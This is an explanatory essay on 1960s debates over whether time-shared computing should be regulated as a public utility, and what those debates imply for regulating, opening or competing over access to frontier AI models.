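# Public utility debates in early time-sharing and what they imply for access to frontier AI

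## Time-sharing, public utilities and access to AI models

Time-sharing lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once by giving each of them short slices of its time. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated an early system in November 1961, and within a few years companies were selling shared computing over telephone lines to businesses that could not afford their own machines. Many people expected this trade to grow into a "computer utility", which would sell computing to the public from central machines as power companies sell electricity. Engineers, economists and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone service and broadcasting, disagreed over whether such a business should have the same legal duties as a power company. Large AI models have revived both the arrangement and the disagreement, since most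 people who use these models do so remotely, on machines that someone else owns.

### Why people shared computers

A typical IBM computer rented for about $30,000 a month in the mid-1960s, according to a figure from the writer Nicholas Carr cited in *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011). *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* (Van Vleck, 2025), a memoir by a programmer who worked on MIT's system, puts the purchase price of the IBM 7094, one of the fastest machines of its day, at about $3.5 million. Only large companies, universities and government agencies could afford such machines. Even MIT, which got its machines from IBM free or at a discount, could use its computer for only one eight-hour shift a day in the early 1960s. The other New England colleges shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third.

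An owner with costs like these wanted the processor busy at all hours, and usually relied on batch processing to achieve this. Programmers handed in their work on punched cards, operators copied the jobs onto magnetic tape, and the computer ran them one at a time. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) reported that removing a single programming error this way usually took several hours and sometimes a whole day. A programmer who corrected errors while sitting at the computer would have worked much faster, but the processor would have stood idle while that person thought. Time-sharing uses that idle time to run other people's requests.

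### How time-sharing works

Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, directed Project MAC, the laboratory that ran the best-known system of the period. His account in IEEE Spectrum (1965) makes it possible to follow a session from the keyboard to the disk:

1. The user sits at a terminal, which at MIT was a Teletype or a modified IBM electric typewriter, and dials the computer through the telephone exchange.
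2. A small separate computer gathers the characters arriving on all the lines, at roughly 100 bits per second each, and passes them to the main machine. There the supervisor, a program that stays in memory permanently, accepts or rejects the call depending on who is calling.
3. When the user finishes a line of typing that calls for work, the supervisor places that user's program in a queue. It runs each waiting program for a short burst, a clock interrupts the processor, and the next program takes its turn.
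4. Main memory is too small for everyone's programs, so the supervisor copies one out to a magnetic drum and brings another in. Engineers called this swapping.
5. The user's programs and data stay on a disk after the call ends, and the user can pick them up again in the next session.

In the simplest version of the third step, the supervisor cycles through the users in a fixed order. Corbató and colleagues wanted every active program to get a burst about once per human reaction time, roughly 0.2 seconds by their estimate, so that the machine would seem to respond to everyone immediately. If *n* people want the processor at once, each gets on average 1/*n* of its speed, but users rarely all want it at the same time. Fano published the complete record of a June 1964 session in which he wrote, corrected and ran a small program for finding prime numbers. He spent 63 minutes at the terminal and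 used 1.3 minutes of computer time, about 2 percent of his time there.

### What sharing did to the cost

Suppose that a user thinks and types for 30 seconds between requests, and that each request needs 1 second of processor time. Alone on the machine, this user completes a request every 31 seconds and leaves the processor idle for 30 of them. A second user can take one of the idle seconds, a third user another, and 31 users fill them all. Agnew (1982), in *The Economics of Time Shared Computing*, gives a general expression for this saturation point, which for a machine with one processor comes to

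*N\** = (*Z* + *T*) / *B*

Here *Z* is the thinking time, *T* is the total machine time a request needs when nobody else is waiting, and *B* is the time it needs at the busiest component. In the example *T* and *B* are both 1 second, so *N\** = (30 + 1) / 1 = 31.

To see the effect on cost, suppose the machine serves users for 200 hours a month, so that its $30,000 monthly rent comes to $150 an hour. Suppose also that each user's own time, terminal and telephone line together cost $10 an hour.

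| Users | Seconds per request, thinking included | Machine cost per request | User's time, terminal and line | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 129.2 cents | 8.6 cents | 137.8 cents |
| 10 | 31 | 12.9 cents | 8.6 cents | 21.5 cents |
| 31 | 31 | 4.2 cents | 8.6 cents | 12.8 cents |
| 62 | 62 | 4.2 cents | 17.2 cents | 21.4 cents |

Each user's share of the rent falls from $150 an hour to less than $5 as the number of users rises to 31. Beyond that, the processor is at its limit of 3,600 requests an hour, so each additional user only lengthens everyone's wait. Total cost is therefore lowest with just enough users to saturate the machine. Real users do not take turns so neatly, and queues form earlier than this simple formula implies. Agnew compared the formula with an exact calculation for a system that saturates at about 22 users, and found that cost was actually lowest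 at between 17 and 28 users, depending on how expensive the machine was relative to the users' time. Costs changed little on either side of the minimum.

The example is close to what happened at MIT. Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, monitored the system there for 112 weekday hours and found an average thinking time of 35.2 seconds and an average processor time of 0.88 seconds per request. With those figures, the formula gives 41 users. An average of nearly 28 people shared the machine during working hours, and Fano (1967), in *The Computer Utility and the Community*, said it could serve about 30. Swapping probably accounts for much of the gap, because Scherr's processor time excludes it. One entry in Fano's 1964 session shows 0.8 seconds of processing and 5.6 seconds of swapping.

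Time-sharing soon made computing cheaper for businesses. In the mid-1960s Time magazine reported that General Electric was offering 25 shared hours a month for $350, or $14 an hour, when the normal rent for an individual computer was $13,000 a month. According to *Timesharing*, in History of Computer Communications, telephone charges made the service unprofitable once a terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Sharing by itself did not favour a single giant supplier, because the gain stops when the machine is full and the next customer needs another one. A stronger case for one supplier depended on large computers being cheaper per calculation than small ones, as a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law held.

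### From shared machine to computer utility

John McCarthy, then a professor at MIT, described the idea of a computer utility in an early and influential lecture in 1961. By Fano's account in IEEE Spectrum, McCarthy ended by proposing a "community utility" that would supply computer power to each customer where, when and in the amount needed. Fano explained the appeal by comparing computers to steam engines. An early steam engine produced more power than any person or animal, but nobody could divide that power among individuals for their daily work until electrical distribution arrived. He thought large computers in 1965 were still at the steam-engine stage.

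Martin Greenberger, who taught industrial management at MIT, brought the idea to a general readership in *The Atlantic* and was more careful about the comparison. Greenberger (1964) calculated in *The Computers of Tomorrow* that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about thirty thousand additions. But a power company can sell electricity in tiny amounts at little extra cost, while supervising many small users and moving their programs around memory could multiply the price of computing several times. Greenberger expected better machines to shrink that overhead. Other differences seemed to him harder to overcome. Computers were forbidding to most people and had no equivalent of the appliances that turn current into something useful. Electricity is also the same for everyone and flows one way, whereas a person at a terminal directs the computation as it runs.

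Greenberger did not take a side on regulation. Power companies were public utilities largely because their equipment was expensive and because competing firms would have strung duplicate lines down the same streets. A computer utility could use existing telephone lines, which weakened the argument for a regulated monopoly. But it would have to write enormous supervisory programs, and several firms doing so separately might waste a great deal of effort. He weighed that waste against the imagination and hard work that competition would encourage. He expected one or two very large firms to dominate even without regulation.

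Project MAC, the nearest thing to a working model of such a utility, was a public project that received $3 million a year from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Running it persuaded Fano that the electrical analogy left out what mattered most to customers. A computer utility would also keep their files, offer them a large stock of ready-made programs and let them work together. By 1967 the system had about 100 commands, and users rather than staff had originated more than half of them. Fano reported that the average user had 34 private files and 27 links to other people's files. Van Vleck likewise calls the importance of shared files the experiment's biggest discovery.

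Unlike a household changing its electricity supplier, someone who left Project MAC's system would have had to move years of work and would have lost the easy connection to colleagues. Fano saw that people would want to reach everyone they dealt with through the same system, which could push customers toward one company. He thought separate companies could prevent this by connecting their systems, much as banks accept one another's checks.

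McCarthy wrote in 1970 that a home terminal linked by telephone to a shared computer had never come about because it cost too much, though each advance in technology made it more feasible.

### What makes a business a public utility

Engineers used "utility" to mean a service that people draw on as they need it, but in law a public utility is a business that provides an essential service under special obligations, often concerning its prices, its quality and whom it must serve. It can be privately owned, as was American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the US telephone system in the 1960s. Telephone companies were also common carriers, which are businesses that must carry or serve all comers on reasonable terms. They filed tariffs, which are published schedules of prices and conditions, with the FCC or state regulators. In return for these obligations, the government shielded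 them from competition.

The duty to serve all comers is centuries old and first applied to businesses such as ferries and ports. As Werbach recounts, the US Supreme Court extended the principle in *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), when it allowed Illinois to set the rates of grain elevators on Lake Michigan. The elevators were private and were not traditional carriers, but the Court considered them "affected with a public interest". Judges then spent decades trying to decide which other businesses fitted that description. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, the Court gave up the attempt and said the phrase meant only that "an industry, for adequate reason, is subject to control for the public good." A legislature therefore has to decide whether the reasons for controlling a computer service or an AI model are good enough, because there is no list of natural utilities to check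 it against.

### How people reach a frontier model

Werbach argued in 2011 that cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing over the internet, had revived the computer utility, including the private files and collaboration that Fano described. Access to AI models mostly follows the same pattern. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it in data centers, where the same chips serve many customers at once. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, therefore spreads the cost of expensive equipment over many people, as time-sharing did. Customers get access in three main ways.

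| Route | What the customer gets | How the customer pays | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | An app or website for a person or an office | A regular fee, usually with limits on use | The developer |
| API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests | A model to build into the customer's own product | By the amount of text or other data sent and received | The developer, and for people who use the finished product, the company that sells it |
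| Cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft | A similar interface inside an existing cloud account | Through the cloud company's bill | The cloud company for the account, and the developer for what it agrees to supply |

Besides price, the terms set how many requests a customer may send, which uses the developer forbids, and when it will withdraw an old version of the model. A large customer can negotiate some of these terms in a fixed-period contract. Most others accept standard terms that the seller can revise. A published price list is not a legal tariff, because the developer does not file it with a utility regulator. A developer may also choose restricted release, giving a model only to selected users, usually because others might misuse it.

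The comparison with the 1960s is weaker in one important respect, because a company that disliked its time-sharing service could rent the same kind of computer for itself if it had the money, while the developer of a closed frontier model normally does not sell copies. Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download and run their learned parameters, and the developer cannot easily take back a copy that someone already has. Today's customers are also freer to switch suppliers. Greenberger worried that programs written for one machine would be useless on another, but a company that uses an API can often send its requests to a rival model after modest changes to its software.

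Three positions on the computer utility took shape in the 1960s, and each has a counterpart in the debate over AI. Supporters of regulation argue that when a few suppliers control a service everyone needs, the law should treat them as public utilities. The engineer Douglas Parkhill raised this possibility for computing in 1966, and others now raise it for frontier models. Supporters of competition would leave the service to rival firms and regulate only an essential input, which in the 1960s was the telephone line and today might be chips, cloud capacity or access to another company's model. Supporters of public provision want government to fund or run its own service, so that schools, researchers and people with little money do not depend entirely on private sellers.

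## The case for regulating computing as a utility

Douglas Parkhill, a researcher at the nonprofit Mitre Corporation, wrote one of the leading books on the subject, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). The book, which Werbach quotes, defines a computer utility as a "general-purpose public system" that would offer many kinds of information processing at once to "a multitude of diverse geographically distributed users". Several of the features Parkhill lists describe any good time-sharing system. Many people use it remotely at the same time, it runs different programs side by side, and each user has at least the facilities a sole operator would have. Users pay fees for access. The operator can add capabilities without shutting the system down, and can expand it indefinitely as more customers arrive.

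Nothing on this list requires a monopoly or a regulator. Parkhill also expected many computer utilities to be private, including special-purpose ones such as airline reservation systems. His legal conclusion makes more sense beside his forecasts. He thought a computer utility would lead to a new monetary system, computerised shopping, shared information services, automatic publishing and better economic planning, which would leave people depending on it for much of daily life. He wrote that one could now consider computer power "a likely candidate for admission to the public-utility club". He had to be cautious because he was discussing an industry that people still only expected, and no household in 1966 relied on a computer as it relied on electricity.

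### From essential service to public control

Lawyers and economists had already worked out a case for regulating telephones and electricity. Applied to computing, it runs like this:

1. Computing will become an essential service. The designers of Multics, the system that MIT planned as the successor to its first one, wanted it to run day and night "in a way similar to telephone or power systems", as *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* puts it.
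2. Each calculation costs less as the supplier's computer gets bigger.
3. Entering the business takes a great deal of capital. A new company must pay for a machine costing millions of dollars, and for the programs that manage it, before it has a single customer.
4. Few suppliers will therefore survive, and perhaps only one in each region.
5. Customers who need the service and cannot buy it elsewhere are at the supplier's mercy, so government should control its prices and terms.

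Grosch's law supplies the link between size and monopoly. In its exact form, the rule held that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so that

*P* = *kC*²

where *P* is computing power, *C* is cost and *k* is a constant. A single supplier that needs power *P* spends √(*P*/*k*). If *n* suppliers divide the same demand equally and each buys one machine, together they spend √*n* times as much. Four companies would thus pay twice what one company would pay to do the same work, and nine would pay three times as much.

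Economists call an industry with costs like these a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can meet all demand at lower total cost than several could. According to a Cato Institute history of electricity regulation, supporters of regulation feared that the dominant firm in such an industry could charge monopoly prices and still keep rivals out, because it could expand output and cut its price whenever one appeared. McNish (2026), in the Vermont Law Review, traces the concept to the late nineteenth century, when economists needed to explain why railroads, telecommunications and electric power did not behave as their theory of competition predicted. As late as the 1990s, people widely used the concept to decide which industries should stay under utility regulation.

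The cost advantage of big computers did not necessarily extend to big companies. Grosch's law describes a single machine, so its saving, like the saving from time-sharing, stops when that machine is full. Parkhill's utility could grow without limit "by various means", but a company that grew by adding identical machines would have had no cost advantage under the law over a rival with one of them. The argument held only if one machine could serve the whole market or larger machines kept becoming available. Whether real costs followed Grosch's law is an empirical question.

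### Privacy as a separate reason

Congress came to the subject through concerns about privacy. A 1965 proposal for a National Data Center would have centralised statistical records that federal agencies held separately. The House Committee on Government Operations heard testimony on the privacy risks in July 1966, and the proposal eventually failed. One witness was Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND. According to *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a blog about the history of information security, Baran told the committee that the industry's chance of avoiding "external regulation" depended on the conduct of everyone involved with time-shared systems.

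Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired a special House subcommittee on privacy, called in 1967 for the regulation of time-sharing. His subcommittee dealt with personal records rather than prices. *Gallagher Again on Privacy Issue* (1968), a notice in Communications of the ACM, reports that he opposed a data bank at a Washington anti-poverty agency and promised to investigate whether federal money was paying for similar ones elsewhere. The privacy argument for regulation does not depend on there being a monopoly, because competing companies that keep their customers' files on shared machines could each misuse or lose them.

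In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) asked whether the industry needed laissez-faire, licensing or regulation, and recommended professional licensing standards to help keep information private. Such a standard is more like a medical licence than a power company's franchise, because it tests whether someone is fit to do the work without limiting how many may do it. Baran's two other proposals were to remove the economic advantage of large companies and to allow free exchange across systems. He thought that advantage came partly from existing communications rules, which let a large company pool its own users' traffic on a shared long-distance circuit but barred customers of different companies from doing the same.

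### Licences, filed prices and a duty to serve

If a time-sharing company had been fully regulated as a utility, like a telephone or power company, it would have needed a licence to open for business, and the regulator might have made that licence exclusive within a territory. The company would have filed its prices in a tariff, which the regulator could have rejected. It would also have had to serve every customer in its territory who was willing to pay, including any small businesses it found unprofitable. It would have had to build enough capacity for them all and get permission before closing down.

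To set prices, a regulator normally adds up the company's costs and allows a fair return on the property it uses to provide the service:

*R* = *E* + *D* + *rV*

*R* is the revenue the company may collect in a year, *E* its running costs, *D* the year's loss in value of its equipment, *V* the value of the equipment still in use, and *r* the permitted rate of return. For example, a company might have one $3.5 million computer that it writes off evenly over five years, with running costs of $500,000 a year and a permitted return of 8 percent. In the first year it may collect $500,000 for running costs, $700,000 for the computer's loss in value, and $280,000 as its return, or $1.48 million in total. If 30 people each use the machine for 200 hours a month, the approved price is about $20.60 per user-hour.

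Regulators had other tools. A nondiscrimination rule, which requires a company to give similarly placed customers the same price, speed and quality, would have stopped it from giving a favoured bank faster responses than a competing bank. Structural separation would have required a computer manufacturer that also sold time-sharing to run the two businesses through separate entities dealing at arm's length. An interconnection duty would have let customers of one system exchange files with customers of another, much as Baran wanted. These three tools can work in a market with several suppliers, while setting prices by the formula above makes most sense when there is only one.

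### Intelligence as a utility

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) begins with a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in March 2026 described "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". *Time* wrote in the 1960s that time-sharing companies were marketing computing "much as a utility sells light or gas", although they could choose their customers and set their own prices. Selling AI by the meter likewise does not create a utility's legal duties, and Altman's comparison does not by itself commit OpenAI to any.

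Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, is concerned with those duties. He treats utilities as a family whose members resemble one another without all meeting the same test. Past members include wharves, slaughterhouses, property insurers and even blacksmiths who shod horses. They have mostly sold services rather than goods, and their customers have mostly used those services as a means to something else. Competition has also tended to work badly for them, for one or more of these reasons:

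- One firm or a few firms can supply the whole market efficiently.
- The service becomes more valuable to each user as others join.
- Some customers have only one practical supplier, perhaps because switching costs too much.
- Firms at the same level have to connect with one another, as national postal services do.

This test is broader than the one Parkhill's contemporaries took from electricity. Natural monopoly is one of several ways to qualify, so evidence that a few AI developers compete vigorously would weaken the case for regulation but would not end it. Cherry (2015) made a related complaint about the dispute over US broadband rules. Opponents had said that treating broadband providers as common carriers was "public utility" regulation and was unnecessary without monopoly power. Cherry argued that the proper legal basis for that treatment was the technical character of the service.

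A family that includes both blacksmiths and insurers is so broad, though, that a legislature cannot tell from resemblance alone which duties to impose. Sitaraman answers that regulation never followed a single blueprint and that its goals should guide the choice. Some goals concern building an industry, such as extending infrastructure across the country and keeping service reliable. Others concern fair dealing, including protection from high prices, poor quality and favouritism. He also includes universal access to the service and the protection of democracy from oligarchy.

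He therefore asks separately which layers of the AI industry warrant regulation and which tools suit each. People usually divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The rough summary below applies his list of features to these layers and matches each with tools from the previous section.

| Layer | How well the utility features fit | Tools that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
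| Chips | Partly. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, but chips are goods that a buyer can own and resell | A nondiscrimination rule when chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Well. Other businesses build on the service, data centers need a great deal of capital, and moving a large system elsewhere is expensive | Filed prices, a duty to serve, and structural separation from the cloud company's own AI products |
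| Models | Fairly well for closed frontier models, which many products depend on, though API customers can often switch | Published terms, a nondiscrimination rule, and notice before the developer withdraws a model |
| Applications | Usually poorly, because a new company can enter cheaply by building on someone else's model | Ordinary consumer and competition law |

Full price regulation would be hardest to apply to models. A regulator can inspect a power station and estimate how long it will last. For a model developer, it would have to decide whether today's customers should pay for failed experiments or for training next year's model, and how quickly to write off a model that a better one may soon replace. A nondiscrimination rule, such as the neutrality rule proposed for model providers, avoids those questions. Utility regulation can also be used alongside other policies. Vanderbilt Law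 School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington* describes an earlier paper by Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, that combined it with industrial policy and a public option, an AI service that government would provide or fund and people could choose to use.

Supporters of the utility model want it for different reasons. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in July 2025, compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, to electric infrastructure. But the article opens with dangerous capabilities. It cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and calls for a public jobs program for workers displaced by AI. Traditional utility duties do little about either problem. A duty to serve all comers could even make misuse more likely,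 since a developer worried about biological weapons needs to be able to turn some customers away. A law meant to guarantee access and prevent misuse would have to state which refusals are acceptable.

### Who benefits from regulation

Critics of public utilities have long argued that the companies end up controlling their regulators, which is known as regulatory capture. The economist Horace Gray made this argument in 1940. He called natural monopoly a "fiction" and wrote that utility status had become "the haven of refuge for all aspiring monopolists" who could not secure a monopoly on their own. Kahn returned to Gray's article 42 years later in *The Passing of the Public Utility Concept*, with more evidence. He had chaired both New York's utility commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, where he helped deregulate the airlines.

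Two of his examples bear directly on computing. In the early 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board had a policy, which lasted five years, of refusing to consider any request to change which airlines could fly which routes. During the 1960s the FCC increasingly restricted cable television to limit its competition with ordinary broadcasters. The FCC would most likely have regulated a national computer utility, and it was protecting an established industry from a new technology while Parkhill and others were writing. But in 1959, 1969 and 1971 it also opened parts of long-distance communication to new companies using microwave radio.

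Falling computer prices would have made protection from competition especially tempting. After two years, the company with the $3.5 million computer would still have $2.1 million of its cost to recover, and its approved price in the third year would be $19 per user-hour. If a newcomer could by then buy an equally powerful machine for $1 million and had the same running costs, its price under the same formula would be about $10.80. The older company could survive at its approved price only if the regulator kept the newcomer out, and the company could plausibly argue that it had bought its computer in good faith to meet its duty to serve.

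Kahn concluded that the faster and less predictably an industry's technology changes, the better competition suits it. He called natural monopoly "a purely static concept", because it describes the cheapest way to supply a market with today's methods and leaves out what rivals might invent. This is a strong argument against price control and exclusive licences for AI models. But Kahn did not want to deregulate everything. His test was how large and lasting a firm's monopoly power was likely to be. He was still not convinced that oil pipelines should be deregulated, partly because he had seen evidence that refiners used their ownership of unregulated lines to exploit oil producers. A cloud company that sells computing to AI developers while offering its own model is in a similar position to those refiners.

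Sitaraman replies that critics who see utility regulation as a product of capture misunderstand its purpose. It is often meant to help businesses, for example by protecting a shipper from a railroad's favouritism or by giving manufacturers reliable electricity at a fair price, so the fact that businesses gain from it does not show that the whole field is a product of capture. An AI start-up that could count on stable access to a frontier model would gain in the same way.

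This is a good answer to anyone who treats every benefit to business as proof of corruption. It does not rebut Kahn's cases, in which regulators protected established companies from new ones, and an established company could easily use one of Sitaraman's own goals, preventing "destructive competition", to argue for such protection. The risk is greatest with rules that control who may enter the market, because a frontier developer with a large legal and testing staff could meet licence conditions that would stop a smaller rival. Nondiscrimination and interconnection duties are less useful to an incumbent, because they bind the company that already has the customers and leave others free to compete for them.

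## The case for competition with fair access to telephone lines

Manley Irwin, who had been an economist on the FCC's staff in 1965, thought the case for utility regulation did not apply to computing. In *The Computer Utility* (1967), an article in the Yale Law Journal, he judged the industry by the nature of its service, its operating costs and its capital costs. He concluded that sellers of computing should compete, but that government had to do something about the telephone lines they depended on.

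### Irwin's three tests

A utility usually sells something that customers need and cannot practically get elsewhere, such as household electricity from the local power company. Irwin could point to about 800 service bureaus, which processed other firms' data for a fee, as alternatives to time-sharing. A business unhappy with its time-sharing supplier could send its payroll to a bureau, rent its own computer or go back to using clerks.

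The number of bureaus is only limited evidence of competition in time-sharing. Bureaus typically ran jobs in batches, so they were a poor substitute for someone who wanted answers while sitting at a terminal, and a small town could still have none even with 800 firms nationwide. In large cities, though, time-sharing companies soon competed directly. In a 1968 article excerpted in History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, Bryan Wilkinson, who ran a time-sharing experiment for a bank, counted at least five companies selling the service around Los Angeles.

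On operating costs, the argument for a utility assumes that a supplier's costs per customer keep falling as it grows. Grosch's law promised this for the computer itself. But a growing company has to look for customers further away, and Irwin stressed that line costs rise with distance. A simple model shows how the two effects pull against each other. Suppose that customers are spread evenly around a computer and that the company serves everyone within *r* miles. Doubling the radius brings in four times as many customers. Under Grosch's law a computer four times as powerful costs only twice as much, so computing cost per customer halves. The average customer, however, is 2*r*/3 miles away and needs a line of that length. Monthly cost per customer is therefore

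*c* = *a*/*r* + (2/3)*tr*

where *t* is the monthly price of a mile of line and *a* is a constant that reflects the price of computers and the density of customers. For illustration, let a mile of line cost $3 a month, and let *a* be 18,000, so that computing costs $600 per customer when the radius is 30 miles.

| Radius served | Computing per customer | Line per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
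| 30 miles | $600 | $60 | $660 |
| 60 miles | $300 | $120 | $420 |
| 95 miles | $189 | $190 | $379 |
| 150 miles | $120 | $300 | $420 |
| 300 miles | $60 | $600 | $660 |

Even if Grosch's law held exactly, rising line costs would have made one giant computer for the whole country a mistake. This weakened the argument for a national monopoly, but in the model there is still a case for regional monopolies, which is what most power companies were. If two companies divided the customers within 95 miles equally, each would buy a smaller machine, and the cost per customer would rise to about $458, a fifth more than with one company.

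Irwin's point about capital costs helps to fill that gap. A power company has to invest in plants and wires that have no other use, which discourages a second company from entering its territory, but a time-sharing company could lease its computer. At the typical IBM rent of about $30,000 a month, six months without customers would cost $180,000, and a company that failed could return the machine. An incumbent that overcharged its region would therefore have had to worry about newcomers, even if one company could serve the region most cheaply. A newcomer still had to write or buy the supervisory programs that Greenberger worried about, and it could not get that money back if it failed.

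### What a small business could afford

Irwin also cited a monthly budget for a small business that wanted time-sharing. The table groups the low ends of the ranges together and the high ends together.

| Monthly item | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Total the business could spend | $750 | $1,700 |
| Computing | $600 | $1,125 |
| Terminal | $100 | $150 |
| Left for the telephone line | $50 | $425 |

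At the illustrative $3 a mile, $50 pays for a line of about 17 miles and $425 for one of about 142 miles. A shop in the city could therefore afford time-sharing when a shop two counties away, with the same income and the same need for a computer, could not. The time-sharing company charged both the same for computing, so the difference came from the price of the line.

A business could avoid leasing a line by dialling the computer as an ordinary call, but outside the local calling area it paid for every minute of connection. Unlike people on a voice call, who talk for most of the time they pay for, a person at a terminal spends most of it thinking and typing. At $150 an hour, the computer time in Fano's 63-minute session would have cost $3.25. A long-distance call of that length at, say, 20 cents a minute would have cost $12.60, nearly four times as much.

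Cheaper computing would also have helped distant customers, who could have put the savings toward the telephone line. Computer makers and time-sharing companies were already competing to cut the price of computing, but a time-sharing company could do very little about the telephone tariff, however efficient it became.

### Baran's case for sharing the lines

Paul Baran reached a similar view from engineering, holding that computer "utilities" were not really utilities. In his 1967 paper for RAND, he observed that the government regulated communications suppliers heavily and computer companies not at all. Computation was getting cheaper so quickly that the main limit on a shared computer had become the cost of connecting its users. Such a business has little in common with a power company, because its own product is getting cheaper without a regulator's help while it buys an expensive input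 from another company's monopoly.

The next year's expanded version, *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (Baran, 1968), put communications at more than half of total cost in some of the systems then under consideration. At that share, Irwin's low-end customer, with $700 committed to computing and a terminal, would have needed at least another $700 for the line, bringing the bill to almost twice the customer's whole budget.

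The ban on pooling traffic, which Baran blamed for part of large companies' advantage, was especially costly for small customers far from a computer. Suppose ten small businesses in one town are each 140 miles from the computer, and a single line can carry ten terminals because each sends little data at a time. If each business needs its own line, it pays $420 a month, which only those near the top of Irwin's range can afford. If the rules let them share a line, each pays $42, not counting the equipment that combines their signals, and even a business at the low end of the range can afford to join.

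Cheaper lines would also have changed the earlier calculation about territory. At a tenth of the line price, the radius with the lowest cost per customer grows from 95 miles to 300, and that cost falls from $379 to $120. A single supplier could then cover a much larger area at low cost. But each customer could also reach suppliers in several cities instead of one, which is why supporters of competition in computing cared so much about communications policy.

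Baran did favour several policies. He wanted free exchange between systems and privacy licences for computer professionals, and he now suggested that these licences might be federal. He also wanted easier licensing of radio and microwave links, and permission to use newer methods such as spread spectrum, which sends a signal across a wide band of frequencies. Such links might have carried data very cheaply and made customers less dependent on the telephone company's wires.

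### The telephone company's terms

According to History of Computer Communications, Irwin repeatedly told Bernard Strassburg, chief of the FCC bureau that oversaw common carriers, that computer users wanted to use the telephone system in ways that AT&T had consistently fought. Baran was among the engineers who lectured to the commissioners. In a speech in October 1966, Strassburg named three unresolved issues: who could enter which business, what lines cost, and how to protect private information. By then AT&T and Western Union had refused lines for a stock-quotation service planned by the Bunker-Ramo Corporation. When the FCC opened a public inquiry, recurring complaints among the 55 responses were that telephone companies had designed their rates for voice and would not let customers connect their own equipment.

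A right to buy a line was not enough, because AT&T also restricted the equipment customers could connect to it. A computer terminal needed a modem to convert data into tones that a telephone line could carry, and AT&T required customers to rent its own model. In June 1968 the FCC struck down the general ban on outside equipment in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephones. AT&T then allowed other companies' modems, but only through a protective unit that its own staff installed and that rented for $2 to $4 a month. This made independent modems more expensive to use, and the unit could not dial or answer automatically, although AT&T's own modems could.

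Irwin and Baran both wanted the government to intervene on telephone lines, and Irwin also discussed a government network. They favored competition among computer companies, with rules for the telephone lines because they were the one input those companies could not supply themselves.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Today's version of this argument is partly a reply to economists who expect frontier AI to become a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost per answer falls as a developer gains customers. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the Minnesota Law Review, rejects that view and warns that antimonopoly measures could raise prices and reduce quality in the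 long run.

Much of the evidence for competition comes from open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which even sceptical observers rated "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early that year. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) concludes that an open model can now follow the leaders within a few quarters and that parts of the model business are becoming commodities. According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, another Chinese model, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, matched the best of the previous generation of American models.

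How far a weaker model can hold down a better one's price depends on the task. Stout cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that buyers should compare what it costs to complete a task. Suppose that an open model costs 50 cents per task and fails at 10 percent of them, and that an employee spends $20 worth of time repairing each failure. The full cost averages $2.50 per task. A closed model that fails at 4 percent adds 80 cents in repairs, so its developer can charge up to $1.70 before the open model becomes cheaper overall. If the open model's failure rate falls to 5 percent, that limit drops to 70 cents. On a task that only the closed model can do, the open model does not limit the price. Open-weight rivals are therefore good evidence against regulating prices for routine uses, such as summarising documents, but weaker evidence against regulating them for the most difficult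 work.

Open weights also protect customers in a way that a second closed supplier does not. Sitaraman observes that services give their providers a kind of power because customers cannot trade them. An open-weight model is more like a good, since a customer can keep a copy and move it to another computer. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that such models prevent lock-in and create rivalry across cloud computing, chips and applications as well as among developers. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it rents out the computers on which many customers would run these models. The point about lock-in could still be right, but a company with free weights still has to pay someone for computing.

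The argument from rapid change is broader. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls markets "a discovery process" in which firms find out which ideas work by trying them. Officials who decided which companies deserved support would have to guess in advance which ideas would work. Thierer is arguing against government ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. A rule requiring equal treatment of customers would still allow most of that experimentation. His argument is stronger against price controls and exclusive licences, for the same reason that Kahn thought utility regulation was a poor fit for fast-changing industries.

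### How far competition can be relied on

Moonshot may have caught up partly by copying. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that the company built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, by training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic had separately disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If followers depend heavily on such copying, better security at the leading companies would widen the gap and weaken the pressure on prices. Stout wants both tighter policing of APIs and open-weight competition, but effective policing may make that competition harder to sustain.

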